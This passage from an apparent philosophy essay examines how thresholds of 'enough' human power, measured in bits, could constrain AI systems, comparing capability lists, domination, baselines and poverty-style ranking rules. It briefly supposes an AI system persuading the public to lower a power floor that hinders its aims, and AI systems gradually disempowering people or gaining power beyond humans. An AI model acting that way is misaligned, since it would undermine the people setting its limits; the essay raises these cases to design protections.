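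Q*_i = all ways of living b open to person i for which r(b) ≥ θ_i in every component

If this set has any members before an AI system affects the person, it must still have at least one afterwards. Otherwise the interaction is impermissible, no matter how well the person scores on the other capabilities.

Separate minimums solve a problem with any single number. Heitzig and Potham's neutrality condition makes all goals count alike, so many trivial options can stand in for a vital one. Someone confined to a room with a phone that offers eight ringtones has eight attainable goals and therefore 3 bits, as many as someone who can choose among eight careers. London and Heidari object more broadly that putting a whole life on one scale implies there is nothing wrong in itself with having to trade any part of life for any other, which some Kantian views deny.

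A designer could split Heitzig and Potham's measure by area of life, although they do not do this themselves. For an area d with its own set of goals G_d, the requirement would be

log2 Σ C_g^ζ ≥ τ_d, summing over the goals g in G_d

If the minimum for movement is 2 bits, the person in the room falls below it, because they can only be where they already are. Bits are less suitable for other entries on the list. A patient needs one effective treatment for an infection, not eight. For goals like this, it makes more sense to set a minimum on the capability C_g itself, such as a 99% chance of getting treatment when ill.

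London and Heidari's condition needs a similar addition if the aim is to protect choice, because it requires only one acceptable way of living to remain open, and a single option counts as 0 bits. They call the condition relatively weak and add another, which protects people's considered life plans. The list also protects some choice, since it includes practical reason and control over one's environment.

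Critics doubt that anyone can write a satisfactory list. Heitzig and Potham say one is difficult to compile and that a system would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply it. To guarantee affiliation, for example, a system would have to recognize friendship, which it would not need to do to count reachable states. London and Heidari offer their model as a shared vocabulary for experts in ethics and AI, and do not currently intend it to be turned into code that checks compliance automatically.

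Part of the reply is that less ambitious lists exist. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) describes one by Doyal and Gough with just two basic needs, physical health and autonomy. A longer, secondary list covers what people require to meet those needs, including clean water, protective housing, health care and education. Public agencies already collect data on many of these. Nussbaum expects communities to specify the capabilities on her list according to local beliefs and circumstances.

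Davies, in *What Do 'Humans' Need?*, argues that thresholds derived from universal goods are either too low or fail people with significant cognitive disabilities. He considers using an individual standard instead, based on whether a person's life is tolerable. London and Heidari account for disability by letting θ_i vary with a person's characteristics, but not with their society or resources. If θ_i did not vary with those characteristics, someone with a profound disability might have a claim that nobody could satisfy.

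That adjustment is risky when the AI system can change those characteristics. London and Heidari count the ability to read as one of them. If a system reads everything aloud to someone for years and their skill fades, the formula, taken literally, could lower their minimum to match, and the system would have done nothing wrong by that standard. Designers could prevent this by calculating each person's minimums from the abilities they would have had without the system.

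### Standing as an equal

Under Elizabeth Anderson's theory of democratic equality, people have enough when they can live together as equals. Kuppler and colleagues summarise the standard as enough for everyone to take part in society as an equal, free from coercion and domination. This requires more than survival or health, since a well-fed person who cannot challenge an official's decision or leave an abusive employer falls short of it. Knight points out that Anderson values the threshold as a means to equality, whereas most sufficientarians think having enough matters in itself.

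The philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as the absence of domination, proposes an "eyeball test" for whether people have enough control. They pass if they can look one another in the eye without having reason to fear or defer to anyone who has the power to interfere with them. Fear that their own society would consider timidity does not count.

No fixed number of bits corresponds to this standard, because the standard depends on what other people could do. A tenant might be able to attain 64 goals if the landlord leaves them alone, but only 4 if the landlord interferes. The system would calculate the tenant's power as 6 bits if it predicts that the landlord will not interfere, and as 2 bits if it assumes the worst. With a floor of 3 bits on predicted power, the tenant would count as having enough, but Pettit would disagree because the tenant still has good reason to keep the landlord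 happy.

A designer who shares Pettit's concern could therefore apply the floor to the power a person would keep if others used their power against them. Heitzig and Potham go partway by suggesting a guard against failures of the AI system, which involves factoring in a small rate at which it becomes permanently corrupt and starts to reduce human power. But domination persists even when the dominating party is likely to behave well, and their approach still weights the danger by its probability, so an unlikely betrayal lowers the score only slightly.

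The usual approach is to count only interference that others could carry out with impunity. If every conceivable interference counted, nobody would pass, since any neighbour could burn down one's house. This rule excludes arson, which courts punish, but can include eviction at will, which may be legal. Counting what others could do, not just what they are predicted to do, also changes what the system should do for people below the threshold. An enforceable lease would raise the tenant's worst case from 2 bits to 6 but leave predicted power at 6, so a system that used only predictions would assign the lease no value.

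### Today's power or power without the system

A designer can avoid deciding how much power is enough by comparing each person's power with a baseline. The simplest baseline is the power that person has today. Heitzig and Potham mention requiring that aggregate power not fall below its initial value. Applied to individuals, this rule sets τ_i to person i's current power. If allocation A is the starting point, the thresholds are 3, 6, 8 and 9 bits.

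This protects people from losing control to the system, and it rests on a modest claim that an AI system has no authority to take away control people already have, whatever a just distribution would be. But it also freezes the present distribution. Starting from A, the system could not choose (8, 6, 8, 8.9), because the fourth person would lose 0.1 bits, even though the first would gain 5. Starting from (0, 8, 9, 10), it would have no obligation to give the first person any control.

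Designers can reduce the first problem by guaranteeing each person either 3 bits or their present power, whichever is lower. This allows the move to (8, 6, 8, 8.9). London and Heidari's model is similar. It protects the minimum for people who have it and requires at least that the interaction not set back further those who already fall short. London and Heidari hold that everyone is entitled to the minimum, but neither rule requires the system to raise people who fall short of it.

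The other common baseline is the power a person would have under a reference policy, for example if the system did nothing. This separates the system's effects from everyone else's. In a drought like the one in the previous section, today's level of power becomes unattainable, but the level people would have without the system also falls, so it remains attainable. Some experiments that protect bystanders use this kind of baseline. Impact measures in AI safety also penalise an agent for departing from a baseline, although Heitzig and Potham object that well-known ones measure what the agent's actions rule out from its own perspective, rather than what humans can do.

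Setting the floor at the power a person would have without the system also avoids the conflict with the off switch from the previous section. The person in that example would have 1 bit without the system, so the floor would be 1 bit and pausing the system would not violate it.

The same flexibility makes this baseline weak against gradual disempowerment. If other AI systems reduce everyone's power by 0.05 bits a month, each person loses 3 bits over five years, and someone who started with 3 has nothing left. A system that compares the world only with what would have happened anyway never breaks its guarantee, because those losses would have happened without it. Similarly, if ten systems are each ready to take over a decision, another will step in when any one holds back, so all ten can meet their guarantees while people lose the decision. A designer could restore the protection by using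 a world without any of these systems as the baseline, but what people could do in that world becomes harder to estimate as AI spreads through the economy.

### How the description of goals changes the number

A threshold of 3 bits only has meaning relative to a list of possible goals. Suppose someone can reliably go to work or stay at home. They have two attainable goals, which gives them 1 bit of power. If an engineer rewrites the list to also distinguish which of four shirts the person is wearing, the two goals become eight, and the person has 3 bits. They now meet the guarantee, although they could always choose their shirt and nothing in their life has changed. Splitting every attainable goal into four adds 2 bits to everyone's score.

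Splitting goals by something outside a person's control has the opposite effect. If a person can achieve each of eight goals with certainty, splitting each goal into four versions, one for each of four equally likely kinds of weather, gives 32 goals with a capability of one quarter each. When ζ = 2, each goal contributes one sixteenth, so the sum is 2 and the person's power falls from 3 bits to 1.

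Only fixed thresholds have this weakness. If a finer list adds 2 bits to everyone's power in every distribution, maximin still ranks the distributions in the same order. So does Heitzig and Potham's aggregate, which rises by 2ξ in each one. Comparisons with a baseline don't change either, because today's power and the power a person would have without the system both rise by the same 2 bits. But a threshold set at a fixed number of bits stays the same while everyone's score rises, so people can pass it just because the list is finer.

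Splitting goals unevenly causes problems for all these rules. Heitzig and Potham warn in an appendix that a separate list of goals can be distorted and manipulated, since some goals may have many more variations than others and some may be much broader. A list might contain a thousand meals but only one entry for getting around town. People who can afford restaurants would then look very powerful, and losing a bus route would barely change anyone's measured power. A company that had to show it met a minimum could lengthen the list where its customers already had plenty of options.

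Heitzig and Potham's suggested remedy is to derive the goals from the system's model of the world, so that every possible state is a goal. If the possible futures branch like a tree, and the person heads for a distant state one step at a time, power follows from a recursive formula:

2^I(s) = 1 + γ_h^ζ Σ p(s')^ζ 2^I(s')

Here p(s') is the probability that the person reaches s' next if they try, γ_h is the discount factor for their goals, and the sum covers all possible next states. The 1 stands for the present state, which the person has already attained. Ignoring discounting, someone who can choose with certainty among eight final states therefore has log2 9, or about 3.17 bits. The formula also needs less computation, because the system no longer has to add up a separate list of goals.

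It does not remove the dependence on description, though, because engineers also decide how finely the world model divides up states. The formula can also give a positive score to someone who has no control, which Heitzig and Potham do not discuss. Suppose a person will pass through seven further states and has no choice at any point. Each state is certain to occur, so each counts as an attained goal. The present state makes eight, so the formula gives this person 3 bits. A threshold based on this version would at least have to subtract the score a person would get if their actions made no difference.

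### A public decision

These problems are reasons for engineers not to pick a number on their own. A legislature or a citizens' assembly could set the level instead, as governments already do for minimum wages and poverty lines. Timmer gives a philosophical reason to accept a threshold chosen this way. He argues that followers of Rawls treat the priority of basic liberties as part of the most plausible conception of justice, not as a law of nature. Sufficientarians can treat a threshold the same way, even if no fact about the world or human nature fixes it.

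People could describe a life that just meets the standard, since few could vote sensibly on whether 3 bits or 4 is enough. The person living it might be able to move within their region, change jobs, refuse medical treatment and appeal against decisions that affect them. Engineers would then calculate how much power that person has, using the same goals and world model as for everyone else, and make the result the threshold. If someone later splits every goal into four, the threshold and everyone's scores all rise by 2 bits, so nobody crosses the threshold because of the change. Hassoun also proposes a procedure for arriving at an account of the minimally good life, which can help to locate the threshold.

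A majority could set a low minimum for people it does not care about. People with very little power are also the least likely to be heard, so a procedure that decides how much control they should have may leave them out. Anderson's standard suggests that whatever people need to take part in the decision must be secure before the decision begins. This rules out some results, such as a minimum that leaves people unable to reopen the question, but it does not settle the full level of control they should have.

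An AI system could also influence where the floor is set. If a high floor gets in the way of its secondary aim, the system could do better on that aim by persuading the public to lower the floor. Designers would have to keep the system out of any debate about the level, or instruct it to judge its own persuasion by the level that applied before it tried to persuade anyone.

### The objection that any threshold is arbitrary

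However the level is chosen, a small difference in power around it can have large consequences. If the threshold is 3 bits, someone with 2.99 bits falls just short, with the equivalent of 7.94 certain goals instead of 8. If people below the threshold have absolute priority, raising this person's power by a hundredth of a bit outweighs any benefit to people who have enough, while the same increase for someone already at 3 bits counts for nothing under the guarantee.

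Timmer separates two objections to setting a threshold. The first is that no such threshold exists. Casal finds it strange that people can "suddenly plummet" from absolute priority to none, and Richard Arneson holds that a small shift in what matters morally should not produce a large shift in what people ought to do. The second is that even if a threshold exists, nobody can establish its exact level. Arneson raised this objection to a proposal to guarantee everyone the resources for "meaningful agency". He argued that such agency comes in degrees and that no single level of it has special significance for justice.

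Some sufficientarians look for a natural boundary, such as the point at which people escape deprivation or become autonomous. On a scale of power, 1 bit is a candidate because it represents a person's last choice between two options, and Heitzig and Potham's aggregate can give that choice especially strong protection. But hardly anyone would call two options enough for a decent life, and higher levels are harder to defend as natural boundaries.

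Timmer replies that many other theories face the first complaint too. Under Rawls's rules, a person whose basic liberties are secure also drops from the highest priority to a lower one. This shows that sufficientarians are not alone in facing the complaint, but it helps an engineer less. Liberties and income are different kinds of thing, so one can see why a theory might treat them differently, but the bit just below 3 and the bit just above it are the same kind of thing. Timmer answers that amounts of one good are easier to compare, and that many people regard freedom from deprivation as more urgent than great wealth even though both are amounts of money. That is convincing for levels far apart, such as 1 bit and 9, but it does not explain why the change should come at exactly 3.

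Yitzhak Benbaji instead proposes several thresholds, with greater but not absolute priority for lower ranges. Suppose, with weights invented for illustration, that a bit is worth 100 points up to the first bit, 10 points between 1 and 3 bits, 2 points between 3 and 6, and 1 point above that. Allocation A then scores 503 and B scores 480.8, so the system keeps A. A hundredth of a bit is worth 0.1 points just below 3 bits and 0.02 points just above, which is a much gentler change. However, large numbers of people can now outweigh anyone's basic control. Taking a person from 1 bit to 0 lowers the score by 100 points, and the system will do it if 101 people who already have more than 6 bits gain one bit each.

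Another approach is to accept that "enough" is vague, as "tall" is, and replace the single level with a range, say from 2.5 to 3.5 bits. The system treats one distribution as better protected than another only if it ranks higher at every threshold in the range. With the lexicographic objective from the previous section and total power as the secondary aim, A ranks above (0, 8, 9, 10) at every threshold in the range, so the protection against sacrificing one person remains. A ranks above B at thresholds up to 3 bits and below B at higher ones, so the system ranks neither above the other and can leave the choice to the people affected.

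A range still has ends, and someone can ask why the lower one should be 2.5. Letting the priority fade gradually between the ends does not fully answer this. No number of benefits to others can outweigh an absolute priority, but enough of them can outweigh a priority with any finite weight, so the change from one to the other must be abrupt. A rule that never lets any number of benefits to others outweigh a person's basic control must therefore either apply this priority at every level, as maximin does, or stop applying it at a somewhat arbitrary level.

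How much an arbitrary threshold matters depends on the alternatives. Societies accept exact voting ages and speed limits because officials and citizens need a rule they can check, even though a slightly different number would work as well. An AI system's errors in measuring power may be larger than the differences between the proposed thresholds. Designers can aim somewhat above the level they want to guarantee, so that a small error does not leave anyone clearly below it.

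### Whether the threshold should rise

As AI systems and the people who control them gain power, 3 bits may come to seem very little. But Frankfurt's standard and London and Heidari's minimums do not rise simply because others have more. Kuppler and colleagues illustrate the idea behind such absolute thresholds with the inequality between millionaires and billionaires, which does not matter if everyone's basic needs are met.

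A fixed threshold for power still takes other people into account, because what a person can attain depends on what others do. Suppose someone could rent any of eight flats, but richer tenants start winning half the contests for each one. With ζ = 2, the person's power falls from 3 bits to 1, and a fixed threshold of 3 bits requires the system to respond. London and Heidari give a similar example, in which keeping a job depends on being able to dress as one's society expects, so the same capability costs more in a richer society. Knight attributes to David Axelsen and Lasse Nielsen the general point that relative deprivation can leave a person with too little freedom in absolute terms.

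The measure leaves out new possibilities that only other people have. Heitzig and Potham require that adding an unattainable goal to the list leave a person's power unchanged. If a technology lets most people live to 150 and one person cannot afford it, that person's score stays the same as long as their old goals remain attainable. A defender of absolute thresholds would say that this person still has as much power as before, and that it was enough. Anderson's standard could give a different answer if other people's longer lives shut this person out of work or politics.

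A relative threshold would follow what others have, but it raises problems of its own. "Half of what is typical" depends on the unit. If the typical person has 8 bits, or 256 goals, half the bits is 4 bits, or 16 goals, while half the goals is 128 goals, or 7 bits. With a threshold at half the typical number of bits, rewriting the list of goals can also change who falls below it. A person with 3.5 bits is below the threshold of 4, but if every goal is split into four, they have 5.5 bits and are above the new threshold of 5. A fixed gap, such as 4 bits below the typical level, avoids this second problem.

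A threshold that depends on other people's power can fall when theirs does. Suppose the typical person has 8 bits and the threshold is set 4 bits below that. If someone has only 3.5 bits, the system could meet the guarantee by reducing everyone else to 7.5, which helps no one. Worse, if everyone falls to 1 bit, nobody is below the typical level and the guarantee still holds. A relative threshold alone therefore doesn't protect humanity as a whole from losing power. Designers who want the threshold to rise with other people's power also need an absolute minimum. They should measure the typical level as it would be without the system, so that the system can't meet the guarantee by lowering it.

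Another question is whether AI systems should count among the others. Heitzig and Potham expect that their system might acquire more power for itself than it gives to people, for instance through research findings that only it can understand. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem if human power grows as well. It would count as a problem under a threshold tied to the power of AI systems, but people might be unable to keep up however much help they had. In the earlier example of choosing from a menu, a person who made mistakes could not get beyond 1.34 bits, no matter how many items the system offered. Limits on what AI systems may control would more directly address the worry that they could dominate people. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* argues that supporters of a minimum have good reasons to accept a maximum as well.

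## Ranking outcomes when some people are below the threshold

Wherever people set the threshold, an AI system will sometimes be unable to bring everyone up to it. Suppose a system that allocates emergency electricity during a long power cut faces the three distributions that a hard constraint could not rank:

- C = (0, 3, 3, 8)
- D = (2, 2, 2, 3)
- E = (1, 2.5, 3, 9)

With a threshold of 3 bits, C gives three people enough and leaves the fourth with no choices. D leaves three people 1 bit short. E leaves one person 2 bits short and another half a bit short. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for ranking such outcomes, and the rules lead to different choices here.

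### One formula for several rules

Write s_i = max(0, τ − I_i) for the shortfall of person i. The economists James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke introduced a family of poverty measures in 1984 that combines shortfalls like this:

F = (1/n) Σ (s_i / τ)^α, summing over the people below τ

Dividing by n and τ doesn't change the ranking as long as every option involves the same people and the same threshold, so the formula simplifies to F = Σ s_i^α. A system using it would choose the option with the lowest F, however much people above the threshold lost, and use its secondary aim to break ties.

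The exponent α determines how heavily large shortfalls count relative to small ones. If α is 0, F is the number of people below the threshold. If α is 1, F is the total shortfall in bits. If α is 2, someone 2 bits short adds four times as much to F as someone 1 bit short. As α increases further, the largest shortfall dominates the sum, and the ranking approaches leximin applied to each person's power, capped at the threshold.

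| Rule | C | D | E | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people below 3 bits | 1 | 3 | 2 | C |
| Total shortfall | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | E |
| Total of squared shortfalls | 9 | 3 | 4.25 | D |
| Lowest power (maximin) | 0 | 2 | 1 | D |

The system chooses C if α is below about 0.75, E if α is between 0.75 and 1.39, and D if α is higher. Under Heitzig and Potham's aggregate, which has no threshold, the choice similarly changes from E to D as ξ rises from 1 to 2. If an option brings everyone up to the threshold, its F is 0 under every version of the formula, so the versions lead to different choices only when every option leaves someone below the threshold.

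The counting rule is the usual reading of Frankfurt. In *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021) describe him as advocating that as many people as possible be above the threshold. Roger Crisp later proposed a version that Benbaji, in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, calls very attractive. According to Bossert and colleagues, Crisp gives absolute priority to people below the threshold, considers how benefits are distributed among them, and is neutral about redistribution above it. An exponent greater than 1 expresses the concern for people far below the threshold by making each bit of power matter more the less its recipient has.

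### The case against counting

Casal objects that counting favours people just below the threshold over those who have least. Suppose a system can either raise one person from 2.9 bits to 3 or raise another from 0 to 2.9. The counting rule requires it to help the first person. The second would gain 29 times as many bits but would still be below the threshold, so the number of people who fall short would not change.

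Under the counting rule, even taking power from the worst-off person can be an improvement. Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022), in *Sufficientarianism*, give an example on a scale from 0 to 1 with a threshold of one half. In one outcome, two people have 3/8 and 1/4. In the other, they have 5/8 and 0. Everyone else has 1 in both. The counting rule ranks the second outcome higher because one more person has enough. A planner following the rule would therefore take everything from the person with 1/4 to help someone who already had more.

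Minimising the number of people below the threshold does not protect the remaining power of someone who cannot reach it. Suppose someone is stuck at 2 bits and the secondary aim is to maximise total power. The system would cut this person to 0 if that raised someone else from 5 bits to 7.1, because the total would go up and the number of people below the threshold would stay the same.

The rule also encourages gambling. Suppose a plan has a one-half probability of raising someone from 2 bits to the threshold of 3, and otherwise leaves them with 0. The system would adopt the plan because the expected number of people below the threshold falls from 1 to 0.5. But the expected shortfall rises from 1 bit to 1.5, and the expected squared shortfall rises from 1 to 4.5.

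The best defence of counting comes from triage. In Frankfurt's example, ten people each need five units of medicine to survive, and only forty units are available. If everyone gets four units, all ten die, but giving five units each to eight people saves those eight. Braio, in *Understanding Triage*, describes a similar problem at a Seattle hospital in 1962, where a new artificial kidney could treat only five patients a week. Halving each treatment to admit ten patients might have saved none of them. *Threshold Considerations in Fair Allocation of Health Resources* (2007) mentions a related criticism that egalitarian and prioritarian allocation in low-income countries can undermine health gains and allow unacceptable standards of care.

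This defence is convincing when having slightly less than enough is almost as bad as having nothing, as with some kinds of control. A person who can prepare only nine tenths of a legal appeal before the deadline has no appeal, and a group one vote short of a blocking minority cannot block anything. But someone whose general power rises from 0 bits to 2 has four attainable goals instead of one, which is a gain even if 3 bits is the standard for enough. A designer could therefore count the people below the threshold for specific capabilities that are useless below a certain level, and use the size of the shortfall for general power.

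The two approaches can also be combined. Timmer (2024), writing about health, distinguishes maximising the number of people who have equal access to adequate health from benefiting those who lack it, and allows for a theory that does both. For power, a simple combination adds a fixed charge k for each person below the threshold to their squared shortfall:

Σ (k + s_i²), summing over the people below τ

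C then scores k + 9, D scores 3k + 3 and E scores 2k + 4.25. The system picks C if k is less than 3 and D if k is greater than 3. It never picks E. A designer who wants a large k has to explain why crossing the threshold is worth so much more than the last fraction of a bit needed to reach it.

### The axioms behind counting

Economists have also studied these rules by looking for axioms, or general conditions, that only one rule can satisfy. A designer who dislikes a rule's results can then see which conditions lead to them.

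Alcantud and colleagues show that four axioms together single out counting:

- **Monotonicity:** an outcome never becomes worse because someone has more and nobody has less.
- **Separability:** the ranking of two outcomes depends only on the people whose levels differ between them.
- **Prioritarian threshold:** there is some level such that giving it to everyone is better than leaving one person below it, however much the others would all have.
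- **Absolute individual improvement:** if one outcome is better than another, raising one person in the better outcome to the highest possible level cannot reverse the ranking, whatever happens to that person in the other outcome.

The ranking of these outcomes depends mostly on the last axiom. Suppose there are two people, a threshold of 3 bits and a maximum of 10, and a rule ranks (0, 2) above (0, 0). By separability, it must also rank (3, 2) above (3, 0). The axioms imply that it makes no difference who occupies which position, so (3, 0) ties with (0, 3), and (3, 2) ranks above (0, 3). If the first person is then raised to 10 in the better outcome and to 3 in the other, absolute individual improvement requires (10, 2) to be at least as good as (3, 3), but the prioritarian threshold requires (3, 3) to be better. The rule therefore cannot rank (0, 2) above (0, 0), so someone with 2 bits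 counts for no more than someone with none.

Absolute individual improvement is about giving someone the best life possible. It applies even when that person was already very close to the maximum and gains almost nothing while someone else loses a lot, so it is less harmless than it seems. Alcantud and colleagues point this out. They aim to explain what sufficientarianism involves, not to defend it, and say that anyone who finds one of the axioms unacceptable must reject the rule. A designer who wants to keep a threshold but avoid counting can reject this axiom.

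Counting also follows if a liberal principle called noninterference replaces both absolute individual improvement and monotonicity. Suppose society ranks one outcome above another, and then one person gains in both or loses in both while everyone else's position stays the same. If that person is still better off in the outcome that society ranked higher, society should not reverse its ranking. The principle has roots in John Stuart Mill's idea that society should leave people alone in matters that affect only themselves. Combined with separability and a prioritarian threshold, noninterference leads to a rule under which the worst-off person can lose everything, even though the principle seems like a natural way to protect human control.

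Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, reach the same rule by ranking allocations of goods such as food and clean water directly, without measuring welfare. Their central axiom, sufficientarian judgment, applies when everyone starts with the same bundle of goods. If a change to Alice's bundle makes society worse off, no later change to Bob's bundle can make society better off. The only rankings that satisfy this axiom, symmetry (people's identities do not matter) and separability are those that count how many people have enough.

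This is because these axioms allow at most two grades of bundle. Suppose there were three grades, good, middling and bad, and both people started with a middling bundle. Giving Alice a bad one would make society worse off. On the sufficientarian view, giving Bob a good bundle after that would not improve the situation. But if a good bundle is better than a middling one for Bob, separability requires it to be better whatever Alice has. The contradiction disappears only if there is no third grade, so each bundle is either enough or not enough.

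Chambers and Ye also consider a weaker axiom, under which Bob's gain may improve the situation but can never fully make up for Alice's loss. In a society of two people, combining this axiom with symmetry and separability leads to a form of leximin. The difference between the two axioms helps explain why counting and leximin disagree about C. Bringing the second and third people up to 3 bits makes up for leaving the first person at 0 under counting, but not under leximin.

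Under another of their axioms, different goods cannot substitute for one another. If a person's loss of food makes society worse off, giving that person extra water cannot make society as well off as before. This usually means that having enough requires a minimum amount of every good, much like the separate minimums London and Heidari propose for basic capabilities.

### Why a sum of shortfalls has costs too

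Bossert and colleagues study rules that respond to how far people fall below the threshold. They start from absolute priority, which compares outcomes first by the situation of the people below the threshold and considers everyone else only to break a tie. Together with other axioms, this leads to a first-stage score of the form

Σ [g(I_i) − δ], summing over the people below τ

Here a higher score is better. They apply the score to lifetime well-being, which I_i replaces here. The function g increases with a person's power, but each additional unit of power adds less than the one before. The constant δ (delta) is at least as large as any value g takes below the threshold. If g(I) = −(3 − I)² and δ = k, the score is the negative of the combined rule above, with a fixed penalty k and squared shortfalls.

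Whether to include the fixed charge depends on one axiom about transfers across the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3 bits, and one person has 3 bits while another has 1. Moving half a bit from the first to the second leaves them with 2.5 and 1.5, so the first person still has more. Under the axiom, this is an improvement, even though two people are now below the threshold instead of one. The transfer also lowers the total of squared shortfalls from 4 to 2.5. With a fixed charge of k for each person below the threshold, the total goes from k + 4 to 2k + 2.5, so the transfer makes matters worse if k is more than 1.5. Bossert and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies the axiom in every case only if the charge is removed. As the charge grows without limit, the rule approaches counting the people below the threshold.

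A different axiom, continuity below the threshold, rules out leximin. It requires that if one outcome is better than another, it must remain better after a sufficiently small change in people's levels. Leximin ranks (1, 2.9) above (1, 1) but below (1.001, 1.001), so a gain of a thousandth of a bit for each person in the worse outcome reverses the ranking, even though the second person would still have 1.899 bits less than in the other outcome. Leximin is therefore extreme in the same way as maximin, even when everyone is below the threshold. A sum of squared shortfalls gives (1, 2.9) a total of 4.01 and (1.001, 1.001) a total of 7.99, so the first outcome remains better.

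But continuity means that enough small shortfalls can outweigh one person's complete loss of control. Under the sum of squared shortfalls, someone with 0 bits adds 9 to the total and someone with 2.9 adds 0.01, so the system would leave one person with no control to save 901 others from being a tenth of a bit short. Raising the exponent from 2 to 4 increases the number needed to just over 810,000, but no finite exponent removes the problem. The rule avoids maximin's extremism below the threshold, but it loses maximin's guarantee that the worst-off person won't be sacrificed to spare many others a small shortfall.

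A second, lower threshold could restore some of that protection. In its survey of the literature, *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci, 2026) describes a proposal by Huseby with a lower threshold for basic needs and a higher one for contentment. A designer could use leximin to bring everyone up to 1 bit, then squared shortfalls between 1 bit and 3. No number of small shortfalls could then justify leaving someone at 0 who could have had 1 bit. The system would still have to impose very large losses on others for tiny gains to people below 1 bit, but it would no longer do so for everyone below 3.

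Adding up shortfalls raises another problem when the system's choices affect who is in the population. Bossert and colleagues use a critical level, at which adding one person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. They prove that this level cannot be below the threshold if the rule also respects absolute priority and counts every gain that harms nobody as an improvement.

To see why, suppose the critical level were 2 bits and the threshold 3. Adding someone with 2.5 bits would then improve the situation of the group below the threshold. Adding the same person with 5 bits would not, because they would be above the threshold. Absolute priority would therefore rank the outcome where they have 2.5 bits above the one where they have 5, even though nobody else's position differs between the two.

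Every additional person below the threshold therefore makes the outcome worse. If the objective covers only an AI system's own users, this could give the system a reason to turn away people who need help. Dividing by the number of people, as the original poverty measure does, creates the opposite problem. If one of four users has too little power, signing up four more who have plenty cuts the proportion below the threshold from a quarter to an eighth without helping anyone. A designer can prevent both problems by fixing in advance which people the objective covers.

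### Separating the test from the ranking

The rules so far use a threshold both to decide whether people have enough and to rank outcomes in which they do not. Basili and colleagues separate these two tasks. They start with a rule that grades each person 1 for enough or 0 for not enough, based on their levels of several capabilities. They prove that such a rule must use thresholds if it meets three conditions: having more of a capability never lowers a grade, each person's grade depends only on their own capabilities, and the same standard applies to everyone. The only exceptions are trivial rules that give everyone the same grade in every case.

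The standard may contain several thresholds, each a different combination of levels that counts as enough. For instance, someone who cannot travel far might still have enough if they have strong control over their home and can take part in work and politics remotely. A person's gap is the number of steps from their current levels to the nearest such combination.

Basili and colleagues then characterise two ways of ranking outcomes by these gaps. For the total gap, the central axiom is translation invariance, which says that adding the same set of gaps to both outcomes does not change their ranking. The axiom explains why total shortfall treats C and D alike. Leave out the fourth person, who has no shortfall in either, and write the gaps of the other three in bits:

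1. (1, 0, 0) ties with (0, 1, 0), because identities do not matter. Adding (2, 0, 0) to both shows that (3, 0, 0) ties with (2, 1, 0).
2. (1, 0, 0) ties with (0, 0, 1) for the same reason. Adding (1, 1, 0) to both shows that (2, 1, 0) ties with (1, 1, 1).

C's gaps, (3, 0, 0), therefore tie with D's, (1, 1, 1). A designer who thinks it is worse to leave one person with nothing than to leave three people each 1 bit short has to reject translation invariance, because it counts each additional bit of shortfall equally, however far below the threshold the person already is.

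The other ranking is a form of leximin that starts with the largest gap. It depends on a condition adapted from the economist Peter Hammond. Under this condition, if one person has the largest gap, reducing it never makes the outcome worse, even if someone else's gap grows by much more, as long as the new largest gap is no bigger than the old one. Applied to bits, this ranking puts D first, then E, then C.

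Neither ranking follows from the grades alone. Basili and colleagues note that someone can use a threshold to judge whether a society has succeeded and almost any other principle, including a utilitarian one, to decide what to do when it has not. A designer who accepts the threshold therefore still has to defend the rule for ranking failures separately.

### From welfare to power

Much of this literature ranks distributions of welfare, but one approach comes close to measuring power. Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani first presented their counting rule for allocating opportunities, which they represented as chances of success. Heitzig and Potham's capability C_g is also a chance of success, reduced for delay, so designers could apply the counting rule to C_g with almost no changes.

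The other rules require a more informative measure of power. For leximin, the measure must show which of two people has less power, but not how much less. Adding up shortfalls also requires a unit in which losses to different people can be compared, and bits and goals measure the same loss differently.

This changes what the system does. A threshold of 3 bits corresponds to 8 goals. The people below it in E have 2 and about 5.7 goals, so they are 6 and about 2.3 goals short.

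| Rule | Choice in bits | C, in goals | D, in goals | E, in goals | Choice in goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number below the threshold | C | 1 | 3 | 2 | C |
| Total shortfall | E | 7 | 12 | 8.3 | C |
| Total of squared shortfalls | D | 49 | 48 | 41.5 | E |
| Lowest power | D | 1 | 4 | 2 | D |

Converting the unit changes the best outcome from E to C under total shortfall, and from D to E under squared shortfall. Like maximin, counting the people below the threshold gives the same best outcome in either unit, because the conversion never changes who is below it.

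Heitzig and Potham use bits because power should add up over the independent parts of one person's life. This reason does not fully settle which unit to use, because adding one person's bits to another's requires the further moral judgement that halving anyone's options is equally serious, whoever they are and however many options they have. That judgement is about fairness and does not follow from the mathematics of the measure, but it is a reasonable starting point, since a person with two options has no choice left after losing one, while a person with 512 would hardly notice.

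Counting steps, as Basili and colleagues do, avoids the choice between bits and goals, but the result then depends on which levels the designers distinguish. Suppose they distinguish levels at 0, 1, 2, 2.25, 2.5, 2.75 and 3 bits. The total gap is then 6 steps in C, 7 in E and 12 in D, where each of the three people at 2 bits is four steps from the threshold. The system would choose C, although E has the smallest total shortfall in bits.

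The figures must also be comparable across people. The system has to use the same list of goals for everyone, or at least similarly detailed lists, and model everyone's mistakes equally well. If it underestimates how well an older person uses a computer, it will record a shortfall that does not exist and may divert help from someone with a real one. Squaring the shortfalls makes such errors add more to the total for people who seem far below the threshold. Overestimating a 2-bit shortfall by half a bit adds 2.25 to the total, while overestimating a half-bit shortfall by the same amount adds 0.75.

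Separability, which requires the system to ignore anyone whose level is the same in both outcomes, is also easier to accept for welfare than for power. If two outcomes differ only in how they divide welfare between two neighbours, it seems reasonable to ignore how happy a third is. But if the third has enough power to overrule the other two, this may affect how much the other two's options are worth. Measuring the power people would keep if others used their power against them, as Pettit's standard would require, would remove much of this difficulty.

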